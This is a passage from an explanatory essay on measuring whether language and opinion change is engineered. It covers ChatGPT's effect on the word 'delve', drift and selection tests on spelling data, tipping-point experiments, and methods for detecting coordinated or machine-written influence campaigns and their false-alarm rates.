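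The later fall is harder to interpret. Use peaked around the middle of 2024, when OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use and "delve" was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid it. Newer models also use the word less, and GPT-5 makes "delve" slightly rarer in the abstracts it polishes. But in science and technology, the interval around the estimate of 15% below baseline includes zero, so use may simply have returned to normal. In sports, "delve" fell without having risen first, which could mean that avoidance spread more widely than the earlier rise in use, or that the baseline had drifted too high after more than three years.

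### Placebo words and placebo dates

A gap between a word and its synthetic control could also be ordinary noise. To check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 100 donors as the treated word, building its synthetic control from the others. For every word, they divided the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it. This ratio was about 4.2 for "delve", and none of the donors had a ratio that high. The chance of ranking first among 101 words by luck is 1 in 101, so *p* = 0.01, the lowest value the test can give. When the team chose donors or weights differently, *p* ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The highest value came from a version with only ten donors, where the lowest possible *p* is 1 in 11.

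"Delve" was famous before anyone ran the test, however, and an investigator who picks a famous case will usually find something. Stronger evidence comes from 3,535 word stems, each covering forms such as "delve" and "delving". For each stem, the team estimated how much the growth of the gap between the word and its synthetic control changed when ChatGPT was released. Among the 36 stems that GPT favors most, 28 sped up, 13 of them by more than chance would easily explain, and 8 slowed down. The growth rate of these 36 rose by about 7% a year on average, against about 1% across all 3,535. These effects are modest. "Delve" is well above the average for the group, but leaving it out barely changes the result.

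Words that GPT avoids did not become correspondingly less common, so people are not simply drifting toward everything a chatbot does. When the team ranked words only by how clearly their use had changed, ignoring GPT's preferences, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". The words that rose included "gpu", the type of chip that AI runs on. A search for sudden changes after 2022 therefore finds many that were not caused by people copying a chatbot.

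To test the timing, the team used placebo dates, pretending that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. All were early enough that the following 18 months ended before the real release. The average change in growth among GPT's favorite words was essentially zero at these dates. It became clearly positive only when the 18-month window reached the real launch, and was largest for an assumed launch in September 2023. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already becoming fashionable. Because each window covers 18 months, the test cannot tie the change to a particular week or rule out a contribution from another event in the same period.

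### An experiment on picking up words

The podcast data cannot show how the words got into people's speech. A podcast host might have picked up a word by talking to ChatGPT, by reading text it had edited, or from a guest. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test the first possibility.

Each participant played a guessing game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used the other word in the pair.

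People routinely adopt a conversation partner's vocabulary, so the results from after the chatbot was gone are more interesting. After three minutes of puzzles, participants described new pictures for an imagined human player, and the figures were then 58% and 23%. When they finally had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

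Random assignment makes an estimated baseline unnecessary here, because the people who heard "cup" show what the people who heard "mug" would otherwise have said. But the experiment covers only a few minutes. The chatbot repeated each word in four rounds, and both words in a pair were already familiar. We don't know whether anyone was still saying "mug" a week later. The experiment shows that talking to a chatbot can by itself change someone's vocabulary, and the podcasts show that vocabulary did change when chatbots arrived. Together they make a good case that AI caused the rise of "delve", at least in one kind of podcast.

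The same two studies also show that estimating what would have happened without AI reveals little about intention. Researchers in the experiment chose the words and instructed the chatbot to push them, whereas there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted people to say "delve" on podcasts. People picked up the words in both cases, and almost none of the experiment's participants noticed. If OpenAI had secretly chosen "delve" to test its influence over the public, the synthetic control, the placebo words and the placebo dates would all have given the same results.

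The later decline raises the same difficulty. Yakura and colleagues describe the newer models' reduced use of "delve" as a reaction by OpenAI. That may well be right, but retraining can also reduce a word's use by accident, and the word counts would be the same either way.

### From words to concepts

AI can alter a society's norms only if people adopt its phrases and keep using them, two stages that Liapis and Panagopoulos call uptake and persistence. A chatbot's phrase that a million people read has no uptake if nobody repeats it, and no persistence if they all repeat it once and forget it. The size of the change attributable to AI then depends on how much machine-derived material people keep using and how far it differs from what they would have used otherwise. Saying "delve" instead of "explore", for example, does not change what anyone thinks.

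Some users matter more than others in this account. If a school copies a chatbot's wording into its grading rules, that wording applies to every later class, while a chatbot's phrase in a text message is soon forgotten. Small effects can also accumulate if the same few models keep producing the same phrases for years.

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects on a ladder. Each rung matters more than the one below it and is harder to study.

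| Rung | What AI might change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Words | How often people use "delve" or "crucial" | Substantial, mostly for English |
| Phrases and formats | Stock expressions, the structure of an abstract | Emerging |
| Framings and arguments | Which side of an issue people present, and how | Experiments, mostly within single sessions |
| Concepts | Definitions and the conclusions people draw from them | None |

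Kobak's study of abstracts and Yakura's study of podcasts both measure word choice, the lowest level of change. At higher levels, Liapis and Panagopoulos cite experiments in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles, and in which a co-writing tool that favored one side of a debate shifted the opinions people reported afterward. Nobody has yet shown such effects accumulating across a whole society. That would take the same steps as the "delve" analysis, but concepts are much harder to count than words, and it is unclear what would serve as a donor concept.

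Frequent use alone does not make a phrase a norm. As evidence of a norm, Liapis and Panagopoulos look for editors or teachers who correct people toward the phrase, people who expect it of one another, or its appearance in style guides and templates. They know of no systematic evidence that machine-derived phrases have become norms.

### When AI keeps things as they are

All these designs detect departures from the baseline, so they can miss an AI system that keeps a norm from changing. This problem has two versions, and only one is a failure of measurement.

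In the first, the norm would have survived anyway. Suppose 80% of business letters open with "Dear", and would have done so without AI, but chatbots now write half of them. *O* equals *B*, so the change attributable to AI is zero. That is correct, but the custom now depends partly on a few companies' software. If one of them changed its model's default greeting, the custom could shift within months.

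In the second version, the norm would have faded without AI. Suppose a phrase fell from 10% of abstracts in 2021 to 8% in 2022 and would have reached 4% by 2024, but chatbots kept it at 8%. The change attributable to AI is 4 percentage points. Kobak's formula, which never projects a decline, gives a baseline of 8% and an excess of zero. A synthetic control could detect the effect if its donors had been declining in the same way and kept doing so. But an investigator would first have to think to look for an effect, and a flat trend rarely raises suspicion.

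Opinions can also become more alike while the average stays the same. If half a population rates a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70, and everyone later settles on 50, the mean is still 50. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes loss of diversity as a sign that AI is entrenching existing beliefs. A language model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model then learns from those users, so everyone ends up counting the same evidence twice, then four times, and so on.

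They show mathematically when this gets out of hand. In their model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which learns from all of them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If

(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1,

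the group never settles on the truth. In simulations where the left side was 0.9, beliefs converged on the right number, while at 1.1 every run converged on a wrong one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so a chatbot with a billion users does not necessarily meet this condition. If the AI averages its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model leaves out conversations between people and any knowledge the AI gets from sources other than its users.

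A second simulation used 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. They held opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that could see all their opinions. The agents began in two camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds their views were nearly identical. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language, but it is weaker evidence about people, who may be more stubborn than a small language model instructed to trust an authority.

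Qiu and colleagues also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, although in some cases diversity rose over time. They suggest the rises may come from users learning to do more with the tool. A new version can also attract different users or different tasks, which would change the mix of messages without changing anyone's views. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the new version.

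## Reading the speed and shape of a change

If planned change followed a different curve from unplanned change, an investigator could identify it from a graph, without a leaked plan or an unaffected neighboring province for comparison. Spelling is a good place to look for such a difference because books record it year by year and language academies publish the dates of their reforms.

### Three speeds of change in books

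Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, tracked 2,541 contests between an old form and a new one in about five million English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. They sorted the contests by who, if anyone, had promoted the new form. The Royal Spanish Academy, which has official authority over Spanish spelling, ordered 23 of the changes in reforms between 1815 and 1954, such as "quando" to "cuando" (when). Dictionaries and newspapers promoted 900 American spellings, such as "center", but could not impose them. The other 1,618 changes happened without regulation. Most of these concern the Spanish past subjunctive, which has two equally correct endings, -ra and -se, but they also include "garbage" displacing "rubbish" in American books.

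| Who promoted the new form | Contests | Course of the change | Pull of the institution (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal institution | 23 | Abrupt switch at the reform | 0.2 |
| Informal authorities | 900 | Smoother, at different times for different words | 0.02 |
| No authority | 1,618 | Gradual, often over many decades | 0.003 or less |

The Academy's reforms took effect about as quickly in 1815 as in 1954, although the data contain only 59 books for 1815 and 2,774 for 1954. American spellings spread much less evenly. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" in American books almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". The -ra ending took two centuries to go from about 20% of uses to about 80%.

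Amato and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with one model. Each year, a small share of writers, *c*, use one form no matter what. The others follow the institution with probability γ, and otherwise copy a form at random from what is already in print. If the institution backs the new form and the committed writers cling to the old one, the new form's share *n* changes from one year to the next like this:

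*n*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)(1 − γ)*n*ₜ + (1 − *c*)γ

The gap between the new form's share and its final level halves every three years with the values that fit the Academy's reforms (γ = 0.2 and *c* = 0.006), and every 30 years with the values for American spellings (γ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.003). In the unregulated cases, γ is close to zero and the change comes from a few writers committed to the new form. For the -ra ending, these make up 0.5% of writers in the model, and the gap halves about every 140 years.

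The study did not test whether γ can be used to detect an institution's influence in an unlabeled curve. Amato and colleagues knew from historical records which contests involved an institution, and they grouped the data accordingly before fitting the model. They also picked only changes that had clearly happened, and left out cases in which chance was the main force. In the formal cases, the new spelling already had an average share of 42% in the year of the reform, so the Academy was often finishing a change that had begun without it.

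The model's own equation suggests that such a test would often fail. Suppose the committed writers and the institution both favor the new form. The equation then becomes

*n*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *n*ₜ + (1 − *A*), where *A* = (1 − *c*)(1 − γ).

Swapping the values of *c* and γ leaves *A* unchanged, so 2% of writers with a firm preference produce exactly the same curve as an institution with a pull of 0.02. The data include a case close to this. The accented spelling of the Spanish adverb "sólo" (only), which Amato and colleagues class as unregulated, has *c* = 0.02 and γ = 0.003, while American spellings have *c* = 0.003 and γ = 0.02. Both changes cover half the remaining distance every 30 years.

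An institution that secretly paid writers to use the new form, or ran AI-written personas that always used it, would raise *c* and leave γ at zero, so its influence campaign would look like unregulated change. The abrupt switch in the Spanish data is a sign of open authority, which printers and schools could obey because they knew about it.

### Ruling out chance

A more modest use of the curve is to test whether anything favored the new form. The frequency increment test, which linguists borrowed from population genetics, checks whether a variant has moved too consistently in one direction for drift (chance in copying) to be a good explanation.

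Under drift, a variant's share is as likely to rise as to fall, so its steps should average zero. The steps also tend to be larger when the share is near one half and when more time passes between measurements. To make them comparable, the test divides each step by its expected relative size. If the share goes from *v*₁ to *v*₂ over a time Δ*t*, the rescaled step is

*Y* = (*v*₂ − *v*₁) / √(2·*v*₁·(1 − *v*₁)·Δ*t*)

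A *t*-test then checks whether the average of these *Y* values differs from zero by more than their scatter would explain. Suppose a new word's share in five successive years is 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.34.

| Step | Change | Divisor | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.424 | 0.094 |
| 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.491 | 0.102 |
| 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.555 | 0.126 |
| 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.620 | 0.129 |

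The average *Y* is 0.113 and the standard deviation is 0.0173. Dividing the average by its standard error, 0.0173/√4, gives *t* ≈ 13 on 3 degrees of freedom. Drift would produce a value this far from zero about once in a thousand series, so we can reject drift.

The steadiness of the rise matters more than its size. The series 0.10, 0.22, 0.15, 0.31, 0.34 starts and ends at the same values as a steadier rise from 0.10 to 0.34, but it gives *t* ≈ 1.3, and drift would produce a value at least that large about three times in ten.

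Rejecting drift means that something favored the new word, but *t* would be the same whether the cause was convenience, fashion, a ministry's schoolbooks or a chatbot's replies.

In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016; final version in *Nature*, 2017, with Newberry as first author), Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could reject drift for only six verbs. In four of these, the irregular form was gaining, including "snuck" over "sneaked" and "lit" over "lighted", although linguists had generally expected verbs to become more regular. Chance alone could explain the change from "spilt" to "spilled", a textbook example of regularization.

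They also showed that drift can produce the S-shaped curve (slow, then fast, then slow again) that linguists had often taken as a mark of selection. A random series that jumps about from year to year can turn into a smooth S once a researcher averages it over longer periods. Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, found that words acquiring a new meaning typically go through a flat phase before the S begins, and reproduced both phases with a model based on a random walk. A sudden take-off after years of quiet therefore doesn't imply that somebody launched the change.

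### How the choice of time periods changes the answer

To apply the test, a researcher has to group the texts into periods, or bins, and there is no single right way to do it. One-year bins may contain too few examples of a rare verb, while 50-year bins hide most of the change. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018) reran the verb study with the texts binned in 13 different ways.

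The overall finding held up, in that most binnings flagged between three and seven of the 36 verbs, but the flagged verbs were not always the same. "Sneak" passed the test for selection in almost every binning that gave each period a similar number of examples, but in none that used periods of equal length. Karjus and colleagues concluded that no verb gave an unambiguous signal. The test is therefore more useful for estimating how common selection is across many words than for settling a dispute about one word. This limits its use for detecting social engineering, because such claims are nearly always about a single change.

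In their simulations, the test usually missed very strong selection, because the new variant took over so fast that most of the series was flat. With 200 generations grouped into ten bins, it missed more than 90% of the strongest cases they highlight. Amato and colleagues found this kind of abrupt switch after official reforms, so the test is weakest where an institution's effect is easiest to see.

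The test also assumes that selection acts in the same direction throughout the period. If a variant rises because people favor it and then falls because they turn against it, the increases and decreases cancel out and the result looks like drift. The word "delve" rose in science podcasts after ChatGPT's release and later fell back, so a researcher who tested the whole period at once could easily conclude that chance alone explained the change.

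### Dating a reform from the curve alone

Later methods deal with some of these faults. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on simulated series to tell drift from selection. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, instead estimated the strength of selection directly and let it change partway through a series. This allowed them to run a test that Amato and colleagues had not attempted, in which they tried to find when selection changed in Spanish spelling data without giving the method the dates of the reforms.

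| Reform | Year of reform | Year detected | Selection on the old spelling, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ss" becomes "s" | 1763 | 1775 | −0.008 → −0.37 |
| "x" becomes "j" | 1815 | 1825 | −0.29 → −0.07 |
| "y" becomes "i" | 1815 | 1815 | −0.30 → −0.06 |
| Some words gain an accent | 1881 | 1890 | −0.05 → −0.21 |
| Some words lose an accent | 1881 | 1880 | +0.13 → −0.53 |

A negative number means that writers were abandoning the old spelling, and the further below zero it is, the faster they were doing so. All five estimates fall within 12 years of the true date, which is good for data grouped into five-year periods. A historian could use a method like this to decide which decade's archives to search.

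In both reforms of 1815, though, writers were already abandoning the old spelling quickly before the Academy acted, and selection against it was weaker afterwards. Guerrero Montero and colleagues take this as further evidence that language reforms often follow existing trends. Someone who saw only the date of the decree and the near-disappearance of the old spelling would overestimate the Academy's influence.

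The method also found changes in selection that match no known reform. These may reflect shifts in taste or quirks of the data. The researchers chose words they knew a reform had affected. In an ordinary investigation, nobody knows whether a reform affected the words, and a turning point in the curve could equally come from a decree, a war or a best-selling novel.

### Outside shocks and word of mouth

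Attention changes much faster than spelling, and the shape of its rise and fall can indicate whether a burst came from outside a social network or grew inside it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, searches for "tsunami" jumped at once and then declined. Searches for a new Harry Potter film built up over weeks, peaked at the release and faded almost symmetrically. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, used these examples to introduce a method for distinguishing the two kinds of burst, which they tested on the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months.

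In the model, people act on what they hear after a delay that is usually short but occasionally very long. The chance of a delay of length *t* is proportional to 1/*t*^(1+θ). Each viewer also brings in an average of μ more viewers. Interest dies out after a few rounds of sharing if μ is well below 1, but the cascade lasts a long time if μ is close to 1, because each round brings in almost as many viewers as the one before.

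These two parts imply that attention can decline in three ways after a peak. The exponents below use θ = 0.4, the value that fitted the data, and the last column follows from them.

| How the burst arose | Decline after the peak | Views on day 10, as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | 1/*t*^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | 1/*t*^0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | 1/*t*^0.2 | 63% |

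*Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* explains that interest spread by word of mouth fades slowest because it has already spread through much of the network by the time it peaks. In the YouTube data, the exponents clustered around these three values. The videos that faded slowly had also built up before their peaks, as the model predicts, while the others had grown little beforehand. About 90% of videos had no burst that the method could classify.

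An investigator can use this to see whether a push caught on. If attention to a topic jumps overnight and has almost vanished ten days later, few people were passing it on, whoever started it. Crane and Sornette mention spam as one possible source of such bursts.

But whether a change began outside or inside a social system does not show whether someone planned it. Nobody planned the tsunami, their model case of an outside shock, while their model case of word of mouth is the release of a Hollywood film, for which a studio chose the date and paid for the advertising. A campaign that feeds a story to a few thousand people each day, through personas or real influencers, could produce the same gradual build-up. In *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, Roehner, Sornette and Andersen (2004) had already asked how anyone could be completely certain that a burst came from inside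 a social system rather than in response to an external shock.

### The same curve from different causes

Different processes can produce the same pattern, a problem called equifinality that also arises with a map of segregated housing. It can make even drift and selection hard to tell apart. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that if some people prefer whatever is popular and others prefer whatever is new, the two biases can cancel out across the population, so the totals look as if everyone were copying at random. Two rival campaigns of equal strength could hide each other in the same way.

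Planners can also use copying, as the designated driver campaign did. In *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe describe a planner who starts a change, steps back and lets social influence do the rest. In their example, a campaign against eating beef reaches half of a population and persuades three-fifths of those it reaches, or 30% of everyone. A third of these converts give up after being teased at barbecues, which leaves 20%. But four-sevenths of the 70% the campaign did not persuade stop eating beef after watching others eat veggie burgers, which brings the total to 60%. Most of that 60% stopped because of other people rather than the campaign.

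Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created such a change in the laboratory in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added planted players who always used a different name.

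In the five groups where planted players made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, a majority of ordinary players adopted it, and with 25% to 27% planted, between 72% and 100% did. In one pair of groups, the group where the new name succeeded had just one more planted player than the group where it failed.

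A simple calculation shows why the threshold is so sharp. The players behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 encounters and chose the name they had seen more often. If 15% of the people a player meets are planted, the chance that at least 7 of 12 encounters are with planted players is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Over many rounds, the higher chance is enough to convert a few ordinary players, who then help convert others.

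The researchers engineered every successful change in this experiment, but players saw only their own choices and their partners', and nothing identified the planted partners. Once a group had switched to the new name, roughly three-quarters of the people using it were ordinary players who had picked it up during the game. A graph of the name's popularity would look the same if the original minority had sincerely preferred it. Centola and colleagues say their results might apply to the Chinese government's use of paid commenters on social media.

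Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal threshold. They tested only ten groups, in a game where nobody had any attachment to the old name. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modeled people who talk in groups instead of pairs and found that a very small minority can sometimes be enough. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, argue that historical records of sudden change do not allow us to identify models that could predict it, so they ran a large laboratory experiment instead. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the experiment showed that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies.

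### Tipping points among language models

Groups of AI systems can tip too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar naming game with language models from 2023 and 2024. The agents, usually in groups of 24, scored points for choosing the same letter as their partner and could see their last few encounters. The groups reliably settled on a shared letter, though the agents were never told to agree as a group.

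When the researchers added agents committed to the other letter, the share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The agents had shown no significant preference when they first chose between the two letters. But as they played, each population came to favor one of them, and a convention of using the other was easy to overturn.

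In groups of Llama 3.1 agents, the lean was strong enough that the group abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A researcher who saw only that such a group had switched could not tell whether anyone had planted agents in it. The lean also did not appear in tests of single agents, so developers who check a model only in one-to-one conversations might miss it.

These results are better evidence about AI agents than about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with biases of their own when researchers use them to simulate societies. The results are directly relevant where AI agents interact with each other, or where many of the accounts in a discussion are automated.

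### What the shape can still reveal

Each of the patterns above has at least one planned and one unplanned example.

| Course of the change | Planned | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | The Academy orders "cuando" | Searches for "tsunami" jump |
| Gradual rise over decades | Dictionary makers promote "center" | The -ra ending displaces -se |
| Build-up, peak and slow fade | A studio releases a film | Friends pass on a video |
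| Sudden reversal of a stable convention | Planted players introduce a new name | Llama 3.1 agents drop the weaker letter |

The shape of a change is more useful for testing a specific claim about its cause than for discovering whether someone planned it. If someone alleges that a campaign started a trend in March, a curve that was already rising steadily in January counts against the claim. The campaign might still have sped up the trend, but an investigator needs a baseline, such as a synthetic control, to estimate by how much.

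The end of a campaign can be as informative as its beginning. Efferson and colleagues explain that where people gain by doing what others do, a change lasts only if it passes the tipping point, after which it continues without further effort. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, the converts in all five failed groups eventually went back to the old name. So if a platform deletes a network of fake accounts on a known date and the opinion they promoted fades over the following months, the opinion probably depended on the accounts. If it persists, either the campaign pushed the population past the tipping point or the opinion would have spread without the campaign. To tell which, an investigator has to find out who was spreading the opinion at the start, when planted voices would still have been a large part of the conversation.

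## Finding coordinated accounts and machine-written text

It takes a lot of work to decide separately what each of 2,000 personas posts and when, so operators take shortcuts, and their accounts end up sharing the same links or posting at the same time. Researchers look for these similarities, and for signs that a machine wrote the posts, to find out who was pushing an opinion early. But real people also act together, and many now write with AI.

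### How to build a coordination network

A coordination network links pairs of accounts that behave more alike than independent users would. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general way to build one.

1. **Choose a trace.** The investigator guesses how the accounts might be working together and picks the behavior that would reveal it. If the aim is to promote a website, the trace could be links to that site. Other traces include identical text, reused images, shared usernames and the minute of posting.
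2. **Record who left it.** The investigator lists which accounts shared which links and drops accounts that shared too few to judge.
3. **Join accounts with traces in common.** Rare links count for more than popular ones, since many unconnected people share the day's biggest story.
4. **Keep only the improbable ties.** Most pairs of accounts have something in common, so the investigator removes the weaker ties.
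5. **Read what the remaining clusters posted.** Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting them by hand to see whether they are automated or malicious, because the network itself does not show either.

One cluster consisted of six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. People change their usernames for many reasons, so none of the accounts would have looked odd on its own, but six accounts are unlikely to swap names by coincidence.

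The fourth step is harder than it sounds because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Suppose 1,000 links circulate in a debate and each account shares 20 of them at random. Two accounts will have 0.4 links in common on average, and the chance that they have eight or more is less than one in a billion. Yet eight shared links don't prove that two accounts are connected, because a million accounts form 500 billion pairs, and nearly 300 of those pairs would have at least eight links in common by chance.

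Some links are also much more popular than others, which makes coincidences more frequent. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, handle both problems by randomly shuffling the links among the accounts 1,000 times, while keeping each account's activity and each link's popularity unchanged. They keep a tie between two accounts only if the accounts rarely look as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data, and they use a stricter cutoff to allow for the number of pairs.

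Shuffling the data rules out chance, but not shared interests, as the reason two accounts look alike. Two strangers who read the same newspaper and support the same party will share many of the same links, and no shuffled version of the data will reproduce that overlap.

### Tests on known campaigns

To measure how often these methods succeed, researchers need campaigns whose members they already know. Twitter, before it became X, supplied many by publishing posts from accounts it had suspended for suspected involvement in information operations. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) studied campaigns from this archive, along with the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections. In an astroturfing campaign, participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently.

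One test for coordinated accounts was based on the expectation that hired posters would copy and paste, because organizers want original and convincing messages but can't easily check how much effort each employee makes. The test therefore linked two accounts if both posted, or both retweeted, exactly the same message within one minute.

On average, this simple rule found 74% of the accounts in each campaign. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake accounts around the 2016 election. In its American campaign, the rule found more than 80% of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. Some of the agency's accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, but copying still connected both groups in one large network. Campaign accounts also tended to post during office hours and to post less on the target country's days off,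 while ordinary users were more active in the evening.

These results may be too optimistic for campaigns in general. Twitter had already caught all but one of the campaigns studied, perhaps because their coordination was easy to see.

Pote and colleagues got much weaker results on 26 campaigns of the same kind. They scored each account by how many kinds of trace (hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and timing) connected it to another account. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. The median campaign reached only 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance. One likely reason for the difference is that Schoch and colleagues required an exact copy of a message, while people who have never met often use the same hashtag.

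Adding another trace, the app each account used to post, raised the median to 0.64. X has since removed this information from public view, and it could mislead even when it was available. Russian accounts appeared linked to Venezuelan ones because both used Twibble.io, a commercial service that posts news articles automatically, but the two campaigns were apparently unrelated. Finding a network is therefore only a first step toward finding out who runs it.

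### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a test with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a campaign, and a test catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 others, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would not belong to the campaign.

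| | Campaign accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, about 8%, belong to the campaign. The test's error rates are close to those that Schoch and colleagues found for the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts they compared with an equal number of ordinary users. In a sample like that, about 99% of flags would be right. The error rates are the same on the whole platform, but more of the flags are wrong because ordinary users outnumber the campaign's accounts by 999 to 1.

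The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right. A second test of the same quality would help even more, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Running it on the flagged accounts would leave 810 campaign accounts and about 100 others, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes often overlap. Supporters who paste the same slogan also tend to paste it at the same time, just after somebody asks them to, so a text test and a timing test would both flag them.

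Narrowing the search is often easier than improving the test. Suppose the discussion groups that the bottled-water association targeted have 10,000 accounts, including the association's 2,000 personas. The original test would flag 1,800 personas and 80 residents, so 96% of its flags would be right. An investigator with a specific claim about who targeted which population can therefore rely on the same test's flags far more than one who searches a whole platform for anything suspicious.

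### Activists and fans also coordinate

Coordinated accounts need not be fake. Fans may agree to post a singer's hashtag at midnight on the day an album comes out, and activists often give their supporters a message to paste. These accounts belong to real people who mean what they post. A coordination network can still correctly link the accounts, because they are coordinating.

Schoch and colleagues tried their test on #allesindenArm, a German hashtag that people used to encourage one another to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They judged it to be a genuine grassroots campaign. Its participants posted the same message at the same time about as rarely as random users did, and had a similar daily rhythm.

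This suggests that the method can tell a grassroots campaign from a hired one, but #allesindenArm was an easy case because participants wrote personal messages, which naturally differed. Supporters who all paste a charity's template would look much more like employees. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to look at what the accounts did before and after the campaign, and whether the charity had openly asked people to take part.

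Calling such a group "fake" can do harm, but its activity may still be social engineering in the sense used here. If a government quietly pays a fan club to promote a policy, genuine fans are carrying out a planned campaign.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

A language model can word the same message in many ways, which weakens any method that looks for copied text. Researchers have responded by using software that compares the meanings of posts. It turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words or are in different languages.

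In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this approach on Telegram, where public channels broadcast messages to subscribers. They collected just over a million messages from 195 channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They had a language model write campaigns about fictional organizations and events, and added these to their copy of the data without posting anything on Telegram. This let them test detectors on real conversation while knowing which channels belonged to a campaign.

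When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for campaigns that pushed their message often, but 16.6% for a quiet campaign. If ten quiet campaign channels were hidden among 195 real ones, it would flag eight of the ten and about 32 real channels, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

The false alarms also affected some political communities much more than others.

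| Type of real channel | Share wrongly flagged, quiet campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Some of these groups are small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the detector tends to flag channels that already resemble one another because they relay the same news agencies and state media. A platform that used it to look for quiet campaigns would mostly accuse members of a few communities. Anyone who uses such a detector should check its errors separately for each group.

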